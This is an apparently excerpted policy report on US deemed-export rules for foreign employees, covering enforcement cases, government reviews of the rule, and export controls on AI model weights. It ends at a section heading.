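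In a case about an employee, the fixed amount of $374,474 is probably the maximum fine, since BIS tells license applicants to value a deemed export at about one dollar. David Peters, BIS's head of export enforcement, has argued that ECRA's fines are "not enough to punish and deter bad actors", according to The Free Press Journal's *US Goes All-In On Export Controls, Bigger Fines, Tougher Enforcement*. He has a point about deemed exports, because one file can contain know-how worth far more than that. But BIS can also deny a company export privileges, and the State Department can debar it from ITAR exports, generally for three years. Debarment would have made it nearly impossible for Boeing to operate, according to Clifford Chance's *Sky-High Penalty* (2024).

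### What disclosure changes

A company that reports its own violation usually pays less. Two subsidiaries of Bosch, the German engineering company, sold about $72 million of sensors and software to Huawei without the required licenses. BIS halved its calculated penalty because Bosch had disclosed the sales and cooperated, but Bosch still paid about $36 million, according to *DOJ's National Security Division Issues First Declination Under New Corporate Enforcement Policy* (Rosenbaum, Townsend and colleagues, 2026). The case involved sales rather than employees' access to technology, but BIS enforces both kinds of violation under the same regulations.

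The Justice Department also declined to prosecute Bosch, under a policy it announced in March 2026. To qualify, a company must voluntarily disclose the misconduct to the department, cooperate fully and fix the problem promptly, and there must be no aggravating circumstances. Rosenbaum and colleagues point out that telling only BIS generally earns no credit from prosecutors. A company that suspects an employee of acting willfully should therefore consider disclosing to both.

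The State Department is vaguer about the discount. In its *Proposed Charging Letter* to Boeing, the department wrote only that it would have charged more violations or proposed a higher penalty without the company's disclosures and cooperation. Delay can count against a company. Microwave Engineering, a Massachusetts company, let one Chinese research scientist see ITAR data on antennas for six months. The company reported the violation itself, but too late, and paid $100,000, according to Steptoe.

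Many small cases probably never become public. In 2022, BIS said it would resolve disclosures of minor or technical infractions within 60 days with a warning letter or a no-action letter, according to the trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg.

Suppose the San Jose company finds that its Chinese test engineer, whose license is still pending, has opened a drawing of the four-tool handler. The company should first cut off the engineer's access that day, because an agency will be much more serious about anything the engineer opens after the company has found the problem. It should also save the logs before the system overwrites them. It can then work out what else the engineer opened and decide with its lawyers what to report.

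### Work begun before a license, or beyond it

Intevac, a manufacturer in Santa Clara, made this mistake. It gave a Russian engineer a login to a server that held drawings, blueprints and part numbers for a product used to make hard disk drives. The technology was in 3E001, the same entry as the San Jose company's assembly procedure. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Order Relating to Intevac, Inc*, the unlicensed releases began in January 2007. Intevac applied for a license on June 5 but released the same technology to the engineer three more times that summer. The bureau granted the license on September 20.

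Intevac disclosed the releases and paid $115,000 in 2014. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2014) charged it with knowledge of the summer's releases and counted its conduct as an aggravating factor. The settlement also covered a file that an employee of Intevac's Chinese subsidiary opened on a Santa Clara server in 2010.

BIS approved the release of the technology to the engineer, so it presumably saw no unacceptable risk in giving it to him. Intevac could have avoided the most serious charges by waiting 15 weeks for the license. Waiting will be harder for a company now, because a license for a Chinese engineer may take a year. A technology control plan would have prevented the summer's releases if it had kept the server folder locked until someone entered a license number and start date. Checking the engineer's nationality before giving him the login would have been enough to prevent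 the earlier releases.

A license doesn't help much if the people doing the work don't know its limits. Boeing's subsidiary Insitu had permission to train Lebanese military pilots on a drone in Washington state, but not to discuss a particular data link. The only safeguard was an email from the program manager to the registrar, who wasn't teaching the course and overlooked the message, and five pilots learned about the link. The pilots weren't employees, but the release took place inside the United States, and the State Department charged Boeing with seven violations for it. A plan that included briefing the instructors would probably have prevented the release.

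### Nationality that nobody checked

Precision Castparts, an Oregon manufacturer, agreed in October 2024 to pay $3 million, according to The Volkov Law Group's *DDTC Fines Precision Castparts Corp. $3 Million for AECA and ITAR Violations*. The U.S. Department of State (2024) had charged it with 24 violations. Employees from Mexico, El Salvador, Honduras, Bhutan, Peru and Burundi at its subsidiary Mold Masters had received data on tools and wax patterns used to cast turbine blades for fighter jet engines, without the required ITAR authorization.

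All of them could legally work in the United States. According to Export Compliance Daily (2024), Mold Masters' previous owners had not confirmed whether the people they hired for these jobs were US persons. They may have assumed that anyone who passed the I-9 check could see the data. Precision Castparts bought the business in 2018, and the employees kept working under the same conditions through 2019.

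This is the easiest kind of violation for a plan's personnel screening to catch. A company that buys another should check the status of everyone on the existing access lists.

### Permissions wider than the project

FLIR Systems, which makes thermal cameras, agreed in 2018 to pay a $30 million fine under ITAR rules, half of which it could spend on compliance. According to the charging letter that Export Law Blog quotes, about 1,350 foreign employees had access to more than 1,400 ITAR files on servers at 22 sites outside the United States. *FLIR fined $30M under ITAR rules* (2018) reports that the case involved dual nationals of Iran, Iraq, Lebanon and Cuba. FLIR disclosed many of the violations, but some continued after it reported them, and it did not make all the fixes it had promised. I-Connect007's *It's Only Common Sense* describes what appears to be the same case and reports that DDTC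 also faulted the company for not collecting the citizenship information it needed to decide who required a license.

FLIR had no records to show who had opened which files. DDTC acknowledged that having access to a file doesn't prove anyone viewed it, but argued that FLIR had transferred the data its employees needed for their jobs. Clif Burns objected in his Export Law Blog post that this made access itself a violation again, two years after the State Department had decided otherwise. He slightly overstates DDTC's claim, which covered only data that employees needed for their work. Still, a company without logs can't easily prove that an employee never opened a file.

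The State Department could count downloads at Boeing because the company had records of them. From 2013 to 2017, three Chinese employees at Boeing sites in China downloaded ITAR data from the company's digital library 25 times. The files included data on the F-15, F-18 and F-22 fighters, the Apache helicopter and two missiles. Employees and contractors in 18 other countries and territories, including Russia, made another 80 downloads. Boeing couldn't establish how many people were involved, or where one of the documents had gone.

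These downloads made up more than half of the 199 violations that Boeing disclosed and then settled in February 2024. The settlement was $51 million, of which $24 million went toward compliance. The recipients at both companies were abroad, so these were not strictly deemed exports, but an open folder in California would expose the same files to foreign colleagues there.

A working plan would have caught both problems early. For example, someone in Beijing with an ordinary Boeing account could have searched the library for "F-22" to see what came up. It is less certain that merely having a written plan would have helped. Clifford Chance notes that Boeing had hundreds of full-time trade compliance staff, yet the Chinese employees' downloads continued for about four years.

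### The wrong classification

RTX, the aerospace company that makes Patriot missiles, agreed in August 2024 to pay $200 million for export violations, and could spend half of it on compliance. In some of the violations, RTX classified technical data on two military aircraft, the E-3 Sentry and the KC-390, under the EAR when the ITAR applied. Chinese employees then received the data, according to Washington Tariff & Trade Letter's *RTX*. JD Supra traces most of the violations to RTX's subsidiary Collins Aerospace, where staff misapplied the ITAR's definition of "specially designed" several times between 2014 and 2023. The U.S. Department of State (2024) reported that RTX disclosed all the violations voluntarily.

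A technology control plan would probably have missed this, because it enforces whatever classification the company has chosen. If someone labels a fighter component as a civil one, the server will open the file to everyone the civil label allows, and an auditor who compares permissions with labels will find that they match. The company has to recheck the labels themselves, preferably with an engineer who did not assign them. The State Department required Boeing to conduct this kind of review for all the hardware and software in its ITAR businesses.

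Deliveries that mix data under different export rules cause a similar problem. In October 2019, Boeing sent technical data on Air Force One to five employees at a center in India as part of a larger delivery of EAR technology. Boeing then promised training and new procedures. The following August, another employee forwarded an email with controlled Air Force One documents to two people at the same center. Marking each document might have helped, because the employee who forwarded the email would have seen the warning.

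### Deliberate violations

Most of these companies were careless, but a few individuals broke the rules knowingly. A compliance specialist at Aviall Services, another Boeing subsidiary, fabricated five export licenses in 2018, and the company relied on them to ship engine parts to Portugal and Turkey. Boeing reported the specialist when it found out. The case involved hardware rather than employees' access, but a technology control plan has the same weakness, because the person who enters the license number is often the person everyone else trusts to check it. A second person could confirm each license against the agency's records.

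In the best-known criminal case about foreign access inside the United States, a federal jury in 2008 convicted John Reece Roth, a retired University of Tennessee professor, of crimes that included giving a Chinese and an Iranian graduate student access to ITAR data from an Air Force drone project. A judge sentenced him to four years in prison. The university's export control officer had warned him about the project, which made it hard to argue that he misunderstood the rules. A plan can't stop a project leader who is determined to ignore it, but it can make sure someone else notices.

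### What the record leaves out

Almost everything public about these violations comes from the companies that committed them. Intevac, Boeing and RTX reported all the conduct that the agencies charged. So did GE Aerospace, which paid $36 million in April 2026 to settle 116 violations, according to the U.S. Department of State (2026). The US subsidiary of BAE Systems agreed to pay the same amount in August for 104 violations. It had disclosed all but one, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *$36 million penalty for export violations*. The published cases therefore come mostly from companies that looked for violations and were willing to report them. Nobody knows how many companies never check their logs and so have nothing to disclose.

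The number of disclosures also depends on how the government treats them. After BIS changed its policy, significant disclosures rose by nearly 70 percent from one 18-month period to the next, according to an official quoted by Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg. Violations seem unlikely to have risen nearly as much. The law firm Troutman Pepper Locke warns that disclosures could fall if the government punishes them more harshly, because companies may then deal with problems internally.

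Whistleblowers can also reveal violations, without relying on the company's own honesty. According to Crowell & Moring, a whistleblower's complaint led to the Justice Department's settlement with Swiss Automation, a defense supplier, over alleged failures to comply with the ITAR.

The recent cases provide little evidence about foreign employees in the United States. GE Aerospace's violations included sending a Chinese supplier data on a military jet engine, according to Lexology's *GE Aerospace to pay $36m for alleged US export breaches* (2026). *BAE Systems' US subsidiary agrees $36 million ITAR settlement* (Lester, 2026) reports that BAE's violations included 38 unauthorized exports of technical data to China, and that the company blamed inexperienced compliance staff and poor systems for tracking authorizations, among other things. BIS has concentrated on sales to Chinese companies, as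 in the Bosch case. The latest published settlement about staff inside the country seems to be Precision Castparts', which covered conduct that ended in 2019.

The size of a fine is a poor measure of how serious a case was. Intevac paid $23,000 per violation and Boeing about $256,000, but BIS counted more than four months of Intevac's releases as one violation, while the State Department mostly counted Boeing's downloads separately. Both companies settled. Intevac neither admitted nor denied the charges and agreed not to deny them in public, so outsiders have only BIS's account of the case.

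There is even less evidence about where the technology went. BIS didn't allege that Intevac's engineer had passed anything to Russia. When employees do steal technology, including at AI companies, prosecutors often rely on trade secret law. The government did find harm to national security in two of these cases. After reviewing the files in the Boeing case, it concluded that some of the exports to China had caused harm, but it didn't state in the charging letter that the Chinese government had obtained the files. According to Breaking Defense, it reached a similar conclusion about an RTX employee who repeatedly visited Lebanon and whose laptop held technical information on three types of missile. In both cases the data had left the United States, so neither finding concerns a foreign employee who read a file inside the country.

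## Whether the rule protects technology, and at what price

Nobody has measured how much technology the deemed export rule has kept from foreign governments. There is no record of the know-how an engineer takes home, or of what an engineer would have taken home if they had been shown it. Official reviews have therefore counted things that are recorded, such as licenses, visas and inspections. Government auditors mostly concluded that the rule had too many gaps, while panels of scientists and executives concluded that it covered too much.

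### Auditors find gaps, 2000 to 2006

In 2000 the Commerce Department's inspector general concluded that compliance with the rule seemed lax. For *Export Controls* (2002), GAO, the audit office of Congress, analyzed a year of the department's licensing data and compared its visa screening with immigration records. GAO also interviewed agents at all eight of the department's enforcement field offices, 11 firms that had deemed export licenses, and 15 that employed foreign nationals but had no such license.

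In fiscal 2001 the Commerce Department approved 822 license applications and rejected three. China accounted for 73 percent of the approvals. With so few rejections, most of the protection had to come from the conditions attached to each license. GAO found that Commerce wasn't checking whether companies met them. Defense Department officials said they would have opposed many of the licenses without those conditions, and they presumed that Commerce was enforcing them. Commerce officials called the checks a low priority. Their enforcement staff couldn't tell whether the features on a chip were smaller than a license allowed or monitor conversations between colleagues, and the officials said the licensing system relies on firms to be honest.

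GAO also looked at how the department searched for companies that should have applied for a license and hadn't. Analysts screened about 54,000 visa applications from abroad and referred 160 cases to field offices, but they couldn't track what happened to those cases. They didn't screen people already in the country, such as foreign students moving into jobs. At least 15,000 people from "countries of concern" had switched to H-1B status that year for work in science and technology. The department replied that most H-1B workers never need controlled technology, and it objected to a list of countries of concern that grouped Israel with Iraq. It conceded that some license conditions were impossible to monitor and said it was working on new conditions.

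The Commerce Department's Office of Inspector General argued in *Deemed Export Controls May Not Stop the Transfer of Sensitive Technology* (2004) that the rule itself was too narrow. Its auditors reviewed the regulations and surveyed two of the department's scientific agencies. At one, the National Institute of Standards and Technology, they found a controlled machine tool of a kind that can make missile parts. The laboratory hosted about 45 foreign researchers at a time, and it was unclear which of them could use the tool or read its manual. The auditors also found that BIS had approved 78 of 107 applications for Iranian and Iraqi nationals over four years, despite a general policy of denying exports to both countries.

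The Office of Inspector General made two recommendations that would have changed the rule for many people. The first would have required a license whenever one was needed for the employee's country of birth, regardless of any citizenship acquired since. A British engineer born in China would have counted as Chinese. The second would have made any one of the six activities in the definition of "use" technology enough for control, so teaching a foreign student to operate a controlled instrument might have required a license.

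Universities objected almost at once, in COGR's *Summary of University Concerns with Commerce IG Report* (2004). BIS sought comment on the recommendations in March 2005 and received 311 responses, which it summarized in the Federal Register (2006). Almost all the comments on the country-of-birth recommendation opposed it. Companies worried about breaking discrimination and privacy laws in the United States and abroad, and many commenters argued that taking a new citizenship shows loyalty in a way that birthplace doesn't. Universities feared that the recommendation on "use" would require them to get licenses for routine laboratory work. Several commenters pointed out that the inspector general had found no case of controlled "use" technology reaching a foreign national illegally.

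BIS withdrew the proposal in May 2006. It wrote in the Federal Register that a "declarative assertion of affiliation" matters more than the "mere geographical circumstances of birth." Its senior officials had told the inspector general in 2004 that they agreed with changing the definition of "use", so the comments probably changed their minds about that.

### Advisers propose a narrower rule, 2007 to 2009

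Many of the comments had attacked the deemed export rule as a whole, and the Commerce Department set up the Deemed Export Advisory Committee to review all of the rule. Norman Augustine, the retired head of the defense company Lockheed Martin, chaired it. The members included a former deputy director of the CIA, the chief executive of the chip equipment maker Applied Materials, and several university leaders. They heard 45 presentations and toured companies and laboratories. The committee's report, *The Deemed Export Rule in the Era of Globalization* (2007), gives their unanimous view that the rule needed replacing.

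The Deemed Export Advisory Committee was struck by how few organizations used the system. Employers filed about 900 applications a year, and three companies had filed 54 percent of the recent ones. Over five years the government had rejected 24 applications, never more than 9 in a year. The committee concluded that many organizations seemed either not to know about the rule or to have found ways of working outside it. It also noticed a weakness in the definition of "use" that BIS had just decided to keep. Two colleagues could each learn about three of the six activities in the definition and then pool what they knew, without either needing a license.

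In place of the existing process, the committee proposed seven questions:

1. Is the person's loyalty tied to a country of concern? If so, deny the application.
2. Is the information classified? If so, deny it.
3. Is the military application truly significant? If so, deny it.
4. Is the knowledge readily available abroad? If so, no license is necessary.
5. Is the work fundamental research? If so, no license is necessary.
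6. Has the employer qualified as a "Trusted Entity"? If so, it can decide for itself.
7. If none of these settles the matter, do the harms of this release outweigh its benefits?

To become a Trusted Entity, an organization would have to train its staff, tell the government who had received controlled information, report violations immediately and accept an annual audit. It could then move people and knowledge internally, including to subsidiaries abroad that it controlled.

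This plan would have been much looser for most technology and stricter for a little of it. Under the third question, even a German engineer would have been refused the most sensitive know-how, which a license exception might otherwise have allowed. Country of birth, which BIS had rejected a year earlier, would have counted again under the first question, but only alongside where the person had lived and what they had done. A person would have been approved unless the government objected within 30 days.

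The NFTC (2008), a trade association, joined 11 other business groups in questioning whether the recommendations were practical. The export lawyer Clif Burns (2007) had already pointed out that the committee hadn't made clear whether green card holders would stay exempt. In *U.S. Commerce Department Announces Steps to Implement Deemed Export Advisory Committee Recommendations* (2008), the Bureau of Industry and Security promised to consider the ideas with the other departments involved, but the seven questions never replaced the licensing process.

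The National Academies' *Beyond "Fortress America"* (2009) made a broader case against the export control system. It argued mainly that military and civilian products now rely on the same technology, so controls that weaken commercial companies weaken the military too. Some companies stayed out of defense work because they thought it would bring them under the controls. A summary in Lab Manager adds that the deemed export rule and visa controls had made American laboratories less attractive to foreign researchers. The harms that the National Academies describe in most detail, such as delays in sharing F-16 spare parts between allies, come from controls on hardware and military cooperation, so they are weak evidence about sharing technology with foreign employees.

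The National Academies' recommendations are more useful here than the examples. Each year, any item that only the United States controls would come off the list unless an agency could justify keeping it. The Academies would restrict unclassified technology only if the United States and its allies can keep it from adversaries and the military advantage will last long enough to build something with the technology.

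### GAO returns in 2011, and what has happened since

GAO's *Export Controls* (2011) found that the problems GAO had identified in 2002 remained largely unfixed. BIS started a program to monitor license conditions in fiscal 2006 but dropped it after fiscal 2007, citing its budget and other priorities. It screened only 150 overseas visa applications in fiscal 2009. Officials said that following up leads produced better investigations than mass screening, but they gave GAO no documents to support this.

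The definition of "use" was still causing problems inside the government. On BIS's advice, the National Institutes of Health applied for 37 deemed export licenses. BIS processed them over 17 months before telling the institutes they no longer needed to apply.

The most quoted finding compares visas with export licenses. From fiscal 2004 to 2009, the United States approved about 1.05 million specialty work visas in high-technology fields for people from 13 countries of concern. In the same years, BIS licensed the release of technology to 3,178 people from those countries, or about one for every 330 visas. GAO treated the difference as a sign of possible risk but acknowledged that not every visa holder needs a license. Many write ordinary business software, and others qualify for an exception. The comparison therefore can't show whether employers are ignoring the rule or seldom need a license.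 GAO asked the Commerce Department to determine how many visa holders should have had licenses, and the department agreed. We would learn more about compliance from that count than from anything else in these reviews.

GAO had wanted immigration data to help identify employers that should apply for licenses, and that gap narrowed in 2011, when the export certification was added to Form I-129.

Later reviews have covered less ground. The inspector general's reports of 2023 and 2024, for instance, dealt with BIS's decision to exempt Chinese nationals in the United States from its new chip controls. Congress has focused more on how BIS handles licenses of every kind. A bill to reform its licensing passed the House Foreign Affairs Committee by 43 votes to 1, according to the Office of Senator Kevin Cramer, a sponsor of the Senate version. Global Sanctions' *Licence Enhancement Act passes House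 Foreign Affairs Committee* (2026) lists the concerns behind the bill, including technology reaching China, growing delays, and uncertainty over "is-informed" letters, with which BIS can impose a license requirement on one company without public rulemaking. The bill would require BIS to publish how its officers apply a "presumption of denial", and an employer could then judge whether applying for a license for a Chinese engineer was worth the wait.

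### Nationality as a stand-in for loyalty

Defenders of the nationality test point to what foreign governments do. Some countries use some of their citizens who work or study in the United States to collect controlled technology, according to intelligence assessments that GAO cited in 2011. A government can also press its own citizens in ways it can't press other people, such as by refusing to renew a passport or making life difficult for parents who still live in the country. Even an employee who is entirely loyal to the company may give in.

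That argument is a good reason to worry about family, money and travel, but a weaker one to go by passport. If an engineer moves from Shanghai to Toronto and becomes Canadian, BIS treats them as Canadian, although their parents are as exposed as before. The rule doesn't cover naturalized US citizens at all, even if their parents are just as exposed. The Deemed Export Advisory Committee compared two British citizens born in Iran, one who grew up there and naturalized recently and one who left as a baby. The current test treats them identically, and so would the inspector general's country-of-birth test.

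The Deemed Export Advisory Committee quoted a US counterintelligence report covering fiscal 2005, which found that the vast majority of foreigners who tried to steal technology had not come to the United States to do so and that foreign agents had not directed them. They discovered that they had access to something valuable, then acted for money, scientific recognition or patriotism. Of these motives, only patriotism has much to do with nationality. If people usually form the intention after they start the job, no check at hiring, of nationality or anything else, will detect it.

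The Deemed Export Advisory Committee's report also cites the Defense Security Service, which attributed only 1 percent of foreign collection efforts to the use of foreign employees, against 34 percent to simple requests for information and 32 percent to attempts to buy the technology. These figures can only include efforts that somebody noticed, and a stranger's email asking for a price is much easier to notice than a colleague copying files. The committee wrote that most export violations it knew of involved US citizens. Citizens presumably do most of the exporting, so this doesn't show that they are a greater risk than foreign employees, but it does mean that a rule that exempts them misses many of the people who break export law.

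An intelligence assessment cited in GAO's *Export Controls*, a 2006 review of universities, called the losses from foreign access to sensitive technology "significant but unquantifiable."

The best argument for using nationality may be that a compliance officer can establish it from a document in minutes, regardless of whether the officer likes the employee. The alternatives are more intrusive. The ITAR's test of foreign contacts involves questions about trips home, payments and friends, and the committee's loyalty assessment would have required a government file on each person. Some engineers would prefer a crude rule to an investigation, but a Chinese engineer who has waited a year for a license might well disagree.

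### The exemption for green card holders

The rule exempts green card holders, so an engineer who needed a license to read controlled technology can read all of it without one once a green card arrives, even though nothing else about the engineer has changed. The Office of Inspector General listed this exemption among the rule's potential loopholes and had been raising it since 1999.

Permanent residency gives some indication of where a person's knowledge is likely to stay. That is a better defense of drawing the line there than the usual one, that the government has to draw it somewhere. Commerce officials told GAO in 2002 that they already counted an intention to apply for permanent residency in an applicant's favor. They also said that nearly all the foreign nationals covered by licenses planned to remain in the United States, but they had no data on how many had left. Extending the rule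 to permanent residents would also clash with the ban on citizenship discrimination, because companies would have a new reason to avoid hiring them.

The timing of a green card depends partly on factors unrelated to risk. Congress limits how many employment-based green cards can go to people born in any one country, and applicants born in India or China typically wait the longest. Country of birth therefore still affects how long an engineer remains subject to the rule, even though BIS refused to use it as a criterion in 2006.

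### Knowledge that is available elsewhere

Withholding technology from a foreign engineer protects very little if the engineer can learn the same thing in another country, and the Deemed Export Advisory Committee believed this had become the normal case. It listed fields in which other countries already led, such as polymer composites in Germany and optical memories in Japan, and predicted that adversaries would get most scientific knowledge from someone else even if US controls worked perfectly. The United States was also the only member of the international export control groups with a licensing system for deemed exports. Other countries relied largely on visa checks, intelligence and intellectual property law.

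The objection is strong for much of the control list but weak for the most important part. It doesn't apply to know-how that only a few companies have, and a two-year delay can be valuable if the technology moves fast. Even the committee would have let the government refuse some help on principle, even if the person could get it elsewhere. The sensible response is to check each entry regularly, as the committee and the National Academies both recommended. The Academies suggested starting with 128 categories on the Commerce Control List that appeared on no international list.

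### Whether the burden drives talent away

The official reviews contain no figures suggesting that the rule, as BIS applied it in the 2000s, kept many people out. It affected several hundred licensed employees a year. The Deemed Export Advisory Committee reported that the average processing time fell from 87 days in fiscal 2002 to 40 in fiscal 2007. The committee also cited surveys in which most planned new corporate laboratories were going to India or China, but the companies had various reasons, and the committee didn't say how much export rules had mattered. None of these reviews counted the researchers who turned down an American job because of a license requirement.

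The burden could become much greater if the government applied the rule widely to AI. Just Security cites a report in The Information that administration officials considered barring foreign employees from frontier models at US companies. Industry objections kept the idea out of an executive order in June 2026. The effect of such a ban would depend partly on how many people at these companies are foreign persons under the export rules. The companies don't publish that number, so estimates rely on two other sets of figures.

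The first comes from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research group at Georgetown University. It estimated that roughly 70 percent of leading US-based AI researchers were foreign-born or foreign-educated as of July 2023. That group is much broader than the legal category because it includes people who have since become US citizens or green card holders, whom the rule does not cover. Taken literally, "foreign-educated" also includes Americans who earned a degree abroad.

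The second comes from MacroPolo's Global AI Talent Tracker, which tracks researchers who publish at top AI conferences. Just Security reports that 38 percent of researchers who published at NeurIPS 2024, a large machine learning conference, and other leading conferences had received their undergraduate education in China, up from 29 percent five years earlier. The article adds that 72 percent of China-educated AI researchers now work at US institutions, though this figure presumably covers only those who published at the conferences.

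MacroPolo's figures show where people went to college, but not their citizenship or visa status. A conference author may also work at a university whose research falls outside the EAR. The figures may miss many of the people who matter most here, because an engineer who trains unreleased models for a company may publish nothing. Neither set of figures measures how many researchers would leave, or never come, if they needed a license.

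Still, both figures are so high that a broad restriction would almost certainly affect many important researchers. It would probably affect Chinese nationals most, who have no general license exception. China is also the main alternative destination, according to Just Security, and runs programs to recruit top researchers, including some with no ties to the country. Some of the people a strict rule kept away from American technology might build the Chinese equivalent instead.

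### Whether a license would have stopped the insiders

In January 2026 a federal jury in San Francisco convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google software engineer, on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets. According to the Justice Department, Ding took more than two thousand pages of confidential information about the chips and software behind Google's AI data centers, uploading them to a personal cloud account over about a year from May 2022. While still working for Google, he discussed becoming chief technology officer of one Chinese company and began founding another.

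The Justice Department described Ding as a Chinese national when it announced the first charges in 2024, but his nationality alone doesn't show that Google needed a license for him. The rule didn't apply if he had a green card. Otherwise, whether Google needed a license depends on how each file was classified, and BIS had exempted Chinese nationals in the United States from its October 2022 controls on advanced chips.

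Suppose Google did need a license, and applied when it hired him in 2019. BIS would have reviewed a resume written three years before the conduct the jury heard about. In the years for which the official reviews give figures, BIS rejected fewer than 1% of applications. An approved license would have let him read the technology he needed for his job, and he stole information that his job gave him access to. A refusal would have prevented the theft, but only by keeping him off the project, along with every other applicant with a similar resume.

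A license might have helped in smaller ways. It would eventually have expired, and a renewal would have brought another government review, though perhaps only after the copying was over. BIS can also require an employer to monitor how a licensed employee uses powerful computers. But a company doesn't need a license to look for large transfers to personal accounts or ask its engineers whether they have a second job, and those checks were much more relevant to what Ding did.

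The rule is even less relevant when the information goes to an American rival. In August 2025 xAI, the developer of the Grok chatbot, sued a former engineer, alleging that he had copied confidential files before leaving to join OpenAI. Giving an American company a competitor's secrets is a deemed export only if controlled technology reaches a foreign person there. Trade secret law applies whatever the engineer's nationality.

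A defender of the rule could fairly reply that it was designed to make the government check certain people before they see certain technology, not to catch thieves. The rule may also deter some people who would fail that check. Court cases can't show how often this happens, because a theft that was prevented doesn't lead to a prosecution. They also leave out thefts that companies don't discover or aren't willing to make public.

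Just Security proposes making the checks depend on what an employee can reach. For most foreign employees of an AI company, the company would check only their legal status and whether they appear on the government's restricted-party lists. Those who query unreleased models or test them for dangerous abilities would also have to answer questions about their foreign contacts. The few who could copy a model's weights or disable its safeguards would face much closer, continuing scrutiny. Repeated checks might have uncovered Ding's dealings in China as they happened, which a review in 2019 could not have done. The proposal is written for foreign employees, but a green card holder or US citizen with the same access could do the same damage. A company that adopted it would do better to apply it to everyone who can reach the weights.

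## Whether model weights, outputs and remote access are covered

Some employees of a frontier developer may be able to copy an unreleased model's weights, while others may only be able to send prompts to the model on a server and read its answers. Those answers may themselves contain controlled technology. Export law treats the weights, the answers and the use of the model differently, so a compliance officer has to consider each separately.

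### The 2025 entry for model weights

Model weights first got their own entry on the control list in January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), known as the AI Diffusion Rule, created ECCN 4E091 for the weights of AI models trained with 10²⁶ or more operations (steps of arithmetic).

BIS was worried about what someone could do with stolen model weights. Anyone who has the weights can more easily remove the safeguards that developers put around their public models. A thief can also copy the file and send it anywhere at once, so a single leak would be very hard to reverse. Other parts of a model matter less to a rival. The architecture may already be public, and a rival who had only that would still need thousands of advanced chips and months of training to produce its own weights.

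The Bureau of Industry and Security used the amount of computing needed to train a model as a proxy for its abilities, and explained in a technical note how to count it. In a simple network, each weight takes two operations to process a piece of training data and four more to work out how to adjust the weights. Training N weights on D pieces of data therefore takes about 6ND operations. By that formula, a model with 1 trillion weights trained on 20 trillion pieces of text needs 1.2 × 10²⁶ operations and falls under the entry, but it would fall well short with half as much text. Fine-tuning counts toward the total, but collecting the training data doesn't.

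Published weights were exempt, no matter how much computing was used to train them. BIS judged that open models did more good than harm for the time being, partly because small research groups use them to study safety. It also knew of no open model above the threshold. If a company trained an open model further and kept the result private, the entry applied only if the extra training exceeded both 2.5 × 10²⁵ operations and a quarter of the computing needed to match the best open model.

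The entry also excluded any closed model trained with less computing than it would take to match the best open one. BIS reasoned that nobody would steal weights worse than those they could download. Each stronger open model could therefore have removed controls from some closed models.

For the remaining models, BIS required a license to export the weights to any country. It would normally have refused the license unless the recipient and any ultimate parent company had their headquarters in the United States or one of 18 partners, which included Canada, the United Kingdom, Japan and Taiwan. A license exception let companies from those places store weights in most other countries, though not in China, if the facility met strict security conditions.

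### Whom the employee exclusion freed

A worldwide license requirement could have stopped a developer's foreign staff from handling weights they had helped to train. BIS avoided most of this problem with an exclusion in section 742.6(a)(13). According to the text of *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025) in AGORA's online archive of AI policies, the requirement did not apply to deemed exports or deemed reexports to "permanent regular employees" of companies whose headquarters or ultimate parent was in the United States or one of the 18 partners.

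Unusually, the exclusion depended on where the employer was headquartered, not on the employee's nationality. A Chinese engineer with a permanent job at an American developer could therefore have received the weights without a license. A British engineer at the California branch of an Indian company could not have relied on the exclusion. A separate subsidiary headquartered in California would have qualified, even with an Indian parent, because only one of the two companies had to be based in a listed country.

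The exclusion also left out short-term staff. It cites section 734.20 of the EAR for its definition, which covers people employed for at least a year and some long-term contractors who work full time for the company and under its direction. A summer intern or an outside tester on a six-week contract would not qualify. BIS described the exclusion more loosely in its explanation of the rule, as covering "persons employed by" these companies, but the regulation itself uses the narrower wording.

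| Foreign person in the United States | Did the exclusion apply? |
|---|---|
| Chinese citizen, permanent employee of a US developer | Yes |
| Chinese citizen, permanent employee of a Japanese company's US subsidiary | Yes |
| British citizen, permanent employee of an Indian company's US branch | No |
| Indian citizen, summer intern at a US developer | No |
| Chinese citizen, outside tester on a six-week contract | No |
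| Iranian citizen, permanent employee of a US developer | Yes, but another control remained |

The exclusion lifted only the license requirement in its own paragraph, which the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had imposed for "regional stability". BIS also controlled the weights, classified as 4E091, for anti-terrorism reasons toward Iran, Syria and North Korea. Read literally, the rule still required a license to release the weights to citizens of those countries, wherever they worked.

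The exclusion didn't let a company send the weights abroad. Copying them to an office in London would have been an ordinary export to the United Kingdom, so the company would have needed either a license or the exception, which came with security conditions.

Under the guidelines that AGORA reproduces, those conditions required data centers storing the weights abroad to vet anyone who could enter without an escort. The guidelines ruled out people who had worked for the government, military or intelligence services of China or another arms-embargoed country, and called for extra vetting of anyone who had worked for a company based in such a country. The test was based on past work rather than citizenship, so it excluded a Canadian who had once worked for a Chinese ministry but could admit a Chinese citizen with no such job history. BIS didn't require American developers to apply this test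 to staff who could access the weights in the United States.

### From unenforced to rescinded

The AI Diffusion Rule was first left unenforced and later rescinded, though lawyers have disagreed about which of the two had happened. The rule took effect on January 13, 2025, but companies didn't have to comply with most of it until May 15. That May, under the Trump administration, BIS announced that it would not enforce the rule and would replace it. The text stayed in the regulations for another year and a half.

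This left companies unsure which older controls still applied, because the rule had rewritten some of them. On May 31, 2026, BIS had to confirm in guidance that a 2023 license requirement still covered advanced chips for the foreign subsidiaries of Chinese companies (*BIS confirms advanced chip license requirements extend to D5 and Macau*, 2026).

The Bureau of Industry and Security's (BIS) *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) formally rescinded the AI Diffusion Rule on November 19, 2026, and confirmed that it "has never been enforced". The new rule removes most of the old one, including ECCN 4E091, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). It keeps one license exception for chip manufacturing and the worldwide reach of a control on foreign-made chips. The employee exclusion was removed along with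 the requirement it narrowed, though BIS is taking comments until January 19, 2027, and could still change the new rule.

China has been moving in the other direction. In October 2026, a few weeks before BIS deleted its entry, China's commerce ministry proposed export controls on frontier model weights (Announcement No. 48).

### What applies to weights now

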